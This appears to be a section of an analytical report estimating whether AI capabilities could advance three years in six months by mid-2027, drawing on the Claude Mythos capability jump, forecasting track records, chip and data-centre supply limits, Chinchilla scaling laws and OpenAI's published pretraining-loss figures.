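Mythos Preview may have been a much larger model. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times the size. If so, Anthropic had achieved some of the gains from future growth in computing power early, and could not keep increasing computing power at the same rate. There is little evidence about the training compute, however. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the training took around 10²⁷ FLOP, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this roughly matches the industry's long-term trend. The run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic.

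Anthropic credited human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had worked without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are sensitive, and it shared more with outside reviewers. A research advance and a larger model could both have contributed, and neither would by itself make the next advance come sooner.

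Anthropic may also have been catching up, as Todd observed that the company had previously lagged on the ECI. If so, some of the rise would not be an advance over the best AI that already existed.

The design of the index may also have mattered. Outside estimates placed Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps on its own. But the estimate Todd cites came from rescaling Anthropic's scores, so it is weak evidence that the jump wasn't real.

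The explanation that matters most for a six-month leap is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Todd thought this unlikely, because the help would have had to come from earlier models. Anthropic's researchers had estimated that Opus 4.6 roughly doubled their productivity, but research also depends on computing power, so overall progress would have sped up by less. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is for October, six months later.

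### The models that followed

If AI had started to accelerate its own development, each new record-setting model should have been further above the old trend than the last. If there had only been a one-off gain, new models should have kept improving at the old rate from a higher level.

Opus 4.7 arrived on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). It returned to the old trend, as Opus 4.8 later did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview's extra capability came from its size. Since neither Opus model set a record, their scores are weak evidence about whether the best models were still accelerating. Nine days was also too short for any help from Mythos Preview to show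 up in Opus 4.7.

Claude Mythos 5 was a better test in June because it did set a record. It scored 161.3 points, 2.4 more than the best version of Mythos Preview. Two months of ordinary progress would add about 2.6 points. Anthropic concluded that the old trend line had "simply shifted up". METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

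On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, which scored 162.1, too close to Mythos 5's score to tell the two models apart. It was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further acceleration but called the picture "not conclusive".

The AECI rose by about ten points in the five and a half months between Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Opus 5 on 24 July, a period that includes the whole Mythos jump. At the old rate, that gain would have taken just under eight months, which gives an acceleration factor of about 1.4. The figure is rough because Anthropic recalculates the scores with every report and the starting score of about 152 comes from a chart. Even if Opus 5 belonged at the top of its 95 per cent interval, at 167.3, the gain would equal about a year of progress at the old rate, and the factor would be slightly over 2.

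The scores end in July, too early to test Amodei's statement that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, may be another sizeable step. METR (2026) considered it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, basing this judgement mainly on a strong result on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. The judgement doesn't show how many years of progress the step represents.

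### The record of forecasters

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

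Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd also predicted that AI would reach 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

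Progress can be far ahead of forecasts without a leap. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between that trend and the older one. AI stayed on the faster trend. Much of the error came from choosing too slow a baseline, though Todd admits he also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

The rise on FrontierMath looks less abrupt on a capability scale. If the benchmark had a slope of 0.3 per point, as in the earlier example curve, going from 40 to 94 per cent would take 10.5 points of capability. At 15.5 points a year, that is about eight months of progress, and the actual rise took about nine. The benchmark's true slope may be different, but a huge rise in the score doesn't require unusual progress.

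The worst misjudgement was about unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve one on the level of a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. The researchers' error of about 28 years doesn't mean that AI made 28 years of progress in under two. AI may have crossed a threshold, as planes did in 1919, if years of improvement on easier problems had no visible effect on famous open ones until models were good enough.

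Forecasts for a single year were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

*AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, has been among the most accurate so far. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. That is a good record for the years before its predicted takeoff, but it doesn't test the takeoff itself, when years of progress would happen in a few months.

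Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and they were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. Applied to a promise of three years' progress in six months, this rule gives an acceleration factor of 2 to 6. The rule is probably too generous here, because the earlier promises did not depend on progress suddenly becoming several times faster.

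## Counting the computing power and time available in six months

Developers will add chips by early June 2027, but earlier orders and construction largely determine how many. Only training runs that are under way or about to start can finish by then.

### How fast computing power grows

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. The total stock of AI computing power grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips suit that work much better.

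The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown slightly faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from four to six.

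| Measure | Growth in a year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5-fold | 2.2-fold |

None of these rates gives much more than a doubling in six months. At its usual rate of fourfold a year, training compute would grow 64-fold in three years.

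Fourfold growth is probably a better guide to the near future than fivefold. Training compute can outgrow a developer's stock of chips only if runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips. Runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027.

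The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers publish too little about newer models to allow more than rough estimates. One forum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, in *My picture of the present in AI*, starts from 300 megawatts of chips, or about 200,000 H100s, which can perform 4 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second. Three months at 40 per cent of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to Greenblatt's guess. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which would be a 15-fold rise in two years, or just under fourfold a year.

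The largest data centres provide a check on these figures. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. On the forum estimate's assumptions, a site of that size could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, some five times the estimate for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview by April 2026, and growth at fourfold a year would also produce a fivefold increase in the fourteen months after that. A developer with sole use of Colossus 2, which several companies share, would therefore only keep up with the trend. Linking distant campuses into one cluster could allow a larger run, though this is still uncommon and nobody has demonstrated it at the largest scale.

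### Why the supply of chips cannot jump

An AI chip combines processors from an advanced production line with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins them in a process called CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. They could try to outbid phone makers for more processors, but they had few other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory.

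These shortages continued into 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that by September TSMC's most advanced processor lines were short of capacity as well. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reported that the memory maker Micron had already sold all the HBM it could make through 2026.

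TSMC is expanding its chip packaging, and its output will reportedly reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. But Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), which gives this figure, also reports a wait of seven to nine months or more for packaging equipment. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) gives six to eight months for equipment and three years for a new plant to reach full production. A machine ordered in December 2026 would probably arrive between June and September 2027. The chips that developers can install before June will therefore come almost entirely from existing production lines and equipment already on order.

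Developers also need buildings to house the chips. Epoch AI's records show no working chips at Colossus 2 in early September 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents six weeks later, but this followed months of construction. In its study of construction times, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to fit out the interior and install and connect the equipment. A building would therefore need its roof by early January to contribute by early June.

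Electrical equipment can take longer to get than the building takes to construct. Giga Energy, an equipment maker, reports that three years is not uncommon for the largest projects, partly because of waits for transformers and switchgear. It advertises six to eight months for its own sites. The company has a reason to make its competitors look slow, but even its fastest advertised time would use up the full six months.

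More money would not remove these delays. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for TSMC's last three years of capital spending. Extra money spent in the next six months would mostly raise prices or move chips from one company to another.

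Moving chips can still make a big difference to one company. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1 site, and its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third, more than three times the first-quarter figure, but higher prices probably account for some of the increase, since the hourly cost of a chip had risen by about 30 per cent by May.

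Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could take over more, but only if its owners were willing to give it up. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) found that available capacity was scarce in March and that rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old.

### Concentrating compute in one training run

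A developer can also make a training run larger without getting more chips, because the final training of a flagship model normally uses only a small part of the company's computing power. The developer can take chips that were running experiments, serving customers or training smaller models and use them all to train one model.

In 2024, OpenAI had far more compute than it used for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only 9.6 per cent of the research figure, or about $480 million, to the final training of released models. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models accounted for much of the rest. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 22.6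 and 12.3 per cent of their research compute on final runs.

If OpenAI had put its whole research budget into one run, that run could have been about ten times as large as all its final runs combined (1 ÷ 0.096 = 10.4). If it had also used the share that served customers, the run could have been 14 times as large. Both figures are upper limits for a run that lasts a full year, which is too long to fit in six months.

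A shorter training run has less total computing power available to it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period, from May to September 2024. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the duration and the price, the run cost $400 million to $500 million. Four months of OpenAI's research budget came to about $1.7 billion, so using every research chip would have made the run three to four times as large.

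Counting chips gives a similar result. Training GPT-4.5 took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, when OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 200,000, including those serving customers. Using all of them would have allowed a training run only two to five times as large.

Companies seem to have about as much room to enlarge the training runs of newer models. The forum estimate for Mythos Preview assumes a 300-megawatt run at a company with a total capacity of one to two gigawatts, so the run would have used 15 to 30 per cent of that capacity. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers. A company with the same split could have made its run 1.7 to 3.3 times as large by stopping all other research, and could have doubled that by turning away every customer.

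A factor of four is therefore generous, and to reach it a developer would have to divert chips from customers and cut experiments. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that customer demand already exceeded the supply of compute in April 2026, so diverting chips would lose the developer revenue. Cutting experiments could damage the model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that before a long run "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". The article gives Grok 4 as a possible warning. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that those rivals had better methods.

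Concentrating chips on a single training run also gives only a one-time gain. Suppose a developer's stock of chips doubles every six months and it normally trains on a quarter of them, so its successive runs have sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If it used all its chips for the second run, that run would have a size of 8 instead of 2. The third could reach 16 if the developer kept using all its chips for training, but that is only the usual doubling. If it went back to training on a quarter of its chips and used the rest for research and customers, the third run would have a size of 4, half the size of the second. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training runs cannot take a growing share of the available compute indefinitely.

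An ordinary doubling of hardware and a fourfold concentration of it would multiply training compute by eight. Three years of progress requires a 1,728-fold increase in effective compute, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 216. At the usual rate, methods take almost five years to improve that much.

### What can finish by June

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days, and the steps between training and release take more time. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, probably about five months after its training ended. Denain and Wu assume a shorter delay of one quarter when they match spending to models.

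A leap in capability requires a finished model, though not a public release. Suppose that training after pretraining takes six weeks and essential tests take two, which would be quick for a model much larger than its predecessors. A 90-day pretraining run would then have to start by about 10 January 2027 to produce a finished model by 5 June. A 165-day run would have needed to start in late October 2026. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next model, would make a run planned for early January miss the deadline.

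If a developer started a 90-day run at the beginning of month four, in early March, pretraining would end in the first days of June, leaving no time for further training. The next generation of models can therefore appear within the window only if developers are already training them or are nearly ready to start.

Developers can use more chips to finish a training run sooner instead of making it larger. A site the size of Colossus 2, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, could in theory repeat the estimated pretraining of Mythos Preview in about 17 days. At that speed, a developer could put a newly discovered method into a model of today's size in March, but could not train a model on several times as much compute in the same 17 days. Time pressure already affects such choices. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that market pressure led OpenAI to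 release GPT-5 rather than spend extra months training it.

Improvements to existing models have the most time to take effect. Developers need only days to let a finished model reason for longer or to add more agents, and they could fit several rounds of reinforcement learning into six months. A new architecture would need to have already done well in smaller experiments for a full-sized run to start by January. Anything that depends on a new chip design will come too late unless the chip is already in production.

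### Unreleased models and apparent leaps

A change in the delay between training a model and releasing it can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose a company's internal models improve steadily and it normally releases each one nine months after training it. If the company then cuts the delay to one month, over half a year the public will see the usual six months of progress plus the eight months the company had been holding back. That is 14 months of progress in six, an apparent acceleration factor of 2.3, although the company's internal progress has not sped up. Lengthening the delay makes progress look slower than it is.

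Shorter release delays could not produce the largest claimed leaps. For the public to see three years of progress in six months while internal progress stayed steady, a company would have to shorten its delay by 30 months. The delays for GPT-4.5 and Mythos Preview lasted only months. Comparing models by the date they finished training would remove most of the distortion, but developers rarely publish those dates.

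## Estimating what larger pretraining runs can add

By June 2027 a leading developer should have about twice the computing power it has now, and one that put almost all its chips into a single run could make that run about eight times as large. How much better the resulting model would be depends on how fast extra computation lowers the loss. Published experiments establish that rate fairly clearly for ordinary growth. OpenAI's newest figures are harder to interpret because the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before.

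### The scaling law

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. Scaling can remove only these two terms, which together are called the reducible loss.

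The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and repeated the fit. They found that the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early and that the team had rounded its published constants too heavily. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

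The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can raise D by 1 per cent only by cutting N by 1 per cent. That shrinks the data term by about 0.37 per cent and enlarges the parameter term by about 0.35 per cent. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

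Combining this with C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, gives

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) = C^0.51 and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b)) = C^0.49.

Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at nearly the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the originals implied about 70. *Chinchilla*, the model Hoffmann's team built to test its advice, used 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the advice after checking how much it depended on details of the analysis.

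GPT-3 was too large for its training data, with 175 billion parameters and fewer than two training tokens for each. According to the corrected formula, the same compute would have produced a better model with about 53 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. That change would have helped about as much as using 1.6 times the compute.

At the best split, both parts of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate:

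reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b)) = C^−0.178.

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, so it removes only about a third. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute.

These shares are more reliable than the absolute levels. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula's optimum is about a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.063. But the estimate of E, the irreducible loss, has a standard error of 0.03, about half that amount, and a trillion parameters is about 60 times the size of the largest model in the original experiments.

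### What six months of growth buys

The table applies the formula to several increases in compute. The last column converts each one into ordinary progress, again assuming that effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year.

| Increase in effective compute | Where it would come from | Reducible loss removed | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Six months of hardware growth | 12% | 3 months |
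| 3.5-fold | Hardware growth and the usual better methods | 20% | 6 months |
| 8-fold | Hardware growth, with four times the usual share of chips in one run | 31% | 10 months |
| 14-fold | The 8-fold run and the usual better methods | 37% | 13 months |
| 1,728-fold | Three years of ordinary progress | 74% | 36 months |

Even a company that staked nearly everything on one run, which it could do only once, would make about 13 months of progress in six months, an acceleration factor of just over 2.

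Developers could also gain by changing how they split compute between model size and training text. They usually train smaller models on far more text than the formula recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the ratio of tokens to parameters at up to 100 times the recommended one. At 100 times, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model a tenth of the recommended size, with a reducible loss about 35 per cent higher. Returning to the best split would then be equivalent to using about 5.4 times the compute, or eight months of ordinary progress. Combined with the 14-fold gain, this would bring the total to about 21 months.

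That is still well short of three years, and the model would need ten times as much computation to generate each token. Reinforcement learning would also need much more computation. A developer might accept this for an internal research model, but it would be an odd choice for one that has to serve millions of people.

### Why small falls in loss can matter

Ten times the compute removes only a third of the reducible loss, but the baseline already includes these diminishing returns. Compute has grown exponentially for years while scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen roughly in a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute has brought a fairly similar gain in measured capability.

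Loss is also an average over every token, including the many that are easy to predict. Suppose that 99 tokens in 100 are easy and the hundredth determines whether a program works. If all the improvement comes on that token, a fall of 0.02 in the average loss lowers the token's own loss by 2, which could raise the probability the model gives it from 10 to 74 per cent. The same average fall could also come from better guesses at variable names and formatting, which would make little difference to anyone.

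There is evidence that a model's loss tracks its ability better than its size does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same kind of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, and on some tasks performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team has also stressed that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

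Nobody knows in advance which abilities a given fall in loss will bring. A modest run could cross several important thresholds at once and look like a leap to users. A larger run could also cross none, so the estimates above are less certain in both directions.

### The supply of text

Doubling compute at the best split requires about 1.4 times as many tokens, and an eightfold increase requires about 2.8 times as many. A developer that has run out of new text can repeat what it has. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that the first few repeated passes over web text are almost as good as new data, while later passes add little. An eightfold increase needs no more than a few passes. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to prevent a leap by June, although developers that already use far more tokens than the formula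 recommends have less room.

With suitable training methods, models can benefit from more repetition of the same data. One study that Satheesh and colleagues describe fixed the amount of text and allowed unlimited compute. It got the best results with weight decay about 30 times as strong as usual. Weight decay keeps pulling parameters towards zero, which discourages memorisation. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models improved results further. Satheesh and colleagues then applied repeated training to molecules, DNA and crystal structures, where a single run matched models trained on 24 to 56 times as much unique data.

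For a six-month leap, the drawback is that every repeated pass takes as much computation as a pass over new text. These methods help a developer with spare chips and too little data, but most developers now have too few chips and data to spare.

Better data can also reduce the compute needed. Patel and Han tested this by combining model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from those years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for the same result 12-fold, and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Because the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

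That is slower than the threefold yearly gain in the table, but the experiment probably misses some of the progress. Many new designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs stable, a benefit that would not show up at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment could also overstate progress, since careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which developers use heavily. How long data continues to drive progress may depend on whether synthetic data can keep extending the supply of text without making models worse.

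Larger efficiency gains do occur. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. A 50-fold gain equals 19 months of ordinary progress. But Magic compared itself with open models rather than the best closed ones, and the gain came from tens of separate changes since late 2024. There is no sign in that history of a single discovery that another company could make and apply in a few months.

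### The supposed wall

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power was growing but there was only one internet to train on. Early the next year, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning instead to reasoning at the time of use. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this in February 2025, because smaller reasoning models beat it in mathematics.

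The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 are evidence against the idea that pretraining has hit a wall. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the base model of GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 was the exception, as its larger pretraining run lowered the loss to near that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI then went back to smaller runs and got more for its money from reinforcement learning.

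The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures to confirm that pretraining had never stopped working and had only become boring next to reasoning models. This seems right about the technique, though OpenAI did have a long pause in results.

### OpenAI's loss since 2022

The figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist that proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 base models (models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning) on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase.

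Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50 per cent. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (37 per cent) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40 per cent). A model at about 0.76 (47 per cent) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

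METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the fall at about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Six months at the new rate therefore equals

0.5 × 0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 3.5 years

at the old one. By this yardstick, the bold claim has already come true at one company. It is the best single piece of evidence for a leap of several years in six months, so it is worth checking carefully.

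### Does it amount to three and a half years of progress?

The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR let the data determine the breakpoint, which tends to maximize the apparent difference between the two periods, and the later period contains only a few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an update in which METR gives a range of four to ten times across different fits. Six months would then equal two to five years.

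Choosing a different baseline changes the result more. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which were released no more than about a year apart. That drop is as large as six months of progress at the new rate, and about as large as the total drop the old rate implies between late 2022 and early 2026. The old rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages one big step with a long period of little lasting improvement, so almost any recovery would look fast by comparison.

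A longer baseline avoids this. If the model at 0.76 dates from about September 2026, when OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the loss fell by 0.23 in just under four years, or about 0.06 a year. The rate since February is then 2.6 times that average, so six months at the recent rate lowers the loss as much as about 1.3 years at the average rate.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers an explanation that fits this pattern. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it had a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used its spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, and outside estimates are that a very large run takes three or four months,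 so partly overlapping runs would fit that timing. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to improve on.

The scaling law supports gw's reading. If effective compute had grown twelvefold a year, it would have increased about 6,000-fold between GPT-4's release and September 2026, shrinking the reducible loss to 21 per cent of its earlier size. The irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, but it must be below 0.68 if OpenAI expects to reach that level. Even if it were 0.68, steady growth would have taken the loss from 0.91 to about 0.73, below the 0.76 that OpenAI reached. The 0.73 figure is rough because the exponent comes from small models and other text. Still, two or three years of postponed progress could produce the whole 2026 fall without any speed-up in research.

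Anthropic provides a comparison, because its pretraining had no such pause. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. The two companies used different data, so the slopes are not directly comparable. But if catching up were the only cause, we would not expect any acceleration at Anthropic. Some of the change may be real and shared by both companies, from better methods, more chips or help from AI.

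### Problems with the measurement

OpenAI measured the loss on code, where developers have concentrated their efforts. A model trained on a larger share of code will predict code better without necessarily improving elsewhere. The difference between subjects can be large. For the same pair of recipes, Magic's efficiency advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 21-fold on mathematics papers and 120-fold on computer science papers. AI also now writes much of the code at leading companies. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the held-out code, later ones might predict it unusually well.

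A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could have made the earlier trend appear to flatten. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model's loss of 0.91 would appear as 0.96. At the old rate of improvement, a difference that size would take about two years. Measuring loss per byte of text, as Magic does, would remove the problem.

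The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog post says this is doubtful, and such a large fall across several successive models would be unlikely to happen by chance. The fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### Loss and capability moved at different times

Epoch AI's index had been rising by 17 points a year, so 3.5 years of overall progress in six months should have raised it by about 60 points. The index did not rise nearly that much. METR observed in a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, that neither this index nor its own capability index shows a matching break in trend in 2026.

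Earlier, by contrast, capability rose with little improvement in pretraining. GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals about 1.3 years of progress at 17 points a year, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), likewise finds that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its base models were hardly improving.

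METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a task. Better reasoning of this kind can raise benchmark scores even when the base model barely changes. On this account, OpenAI's progress came mainly from reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining contributed more in 2026. Overall capability could then keep rising at a similar rate while the loss suddenly fell much faster. METR published this explanation in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

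A more worrying possibility is that the benefits of the better base models have yet to arrive. Pretraining gives a model much of the knowledge that reinforcement learning later teaches it to use, and developers may need time to adapt reinforcement learning to a stronger base model. Some of the capability gains from the 2026 fall in loss would then appear in the first half of 2027. The present data cannot rule this out, but the capability indices do show that when loss falls seven times as fast, the finished models need not improve at anything close to seven times the rate, at least over the first several months.

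Plotting loss against training compute, as Raschka would like to see, would help separate the gains due to larger runs from those due to better methods. If the new models lie on the old curve at higher compute, OpenAI mainly used more compute for pretraining. If they lie well below it, its methods improved, and the dates each model finished training would show how quickly. The same plot for ordinary prose would show how much of the gain is specific to code.

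The next few models will also provide a test. Starting from a loss of 0.76 in September 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around the end of January 2027 and 0.68 by mid-March if it kept up the recent rate. At the four-year average, it would reach those levels in autumn 2027 and early 2028. OpenAI's chart already includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the fast period had not obviously ended by November. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If the loss reaches 0.68 by spring, catching up will be a less convincing explanation, because OpenAI should by then have made most of the progress it had postponed.

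## Estimating what more reinforcement learning can add

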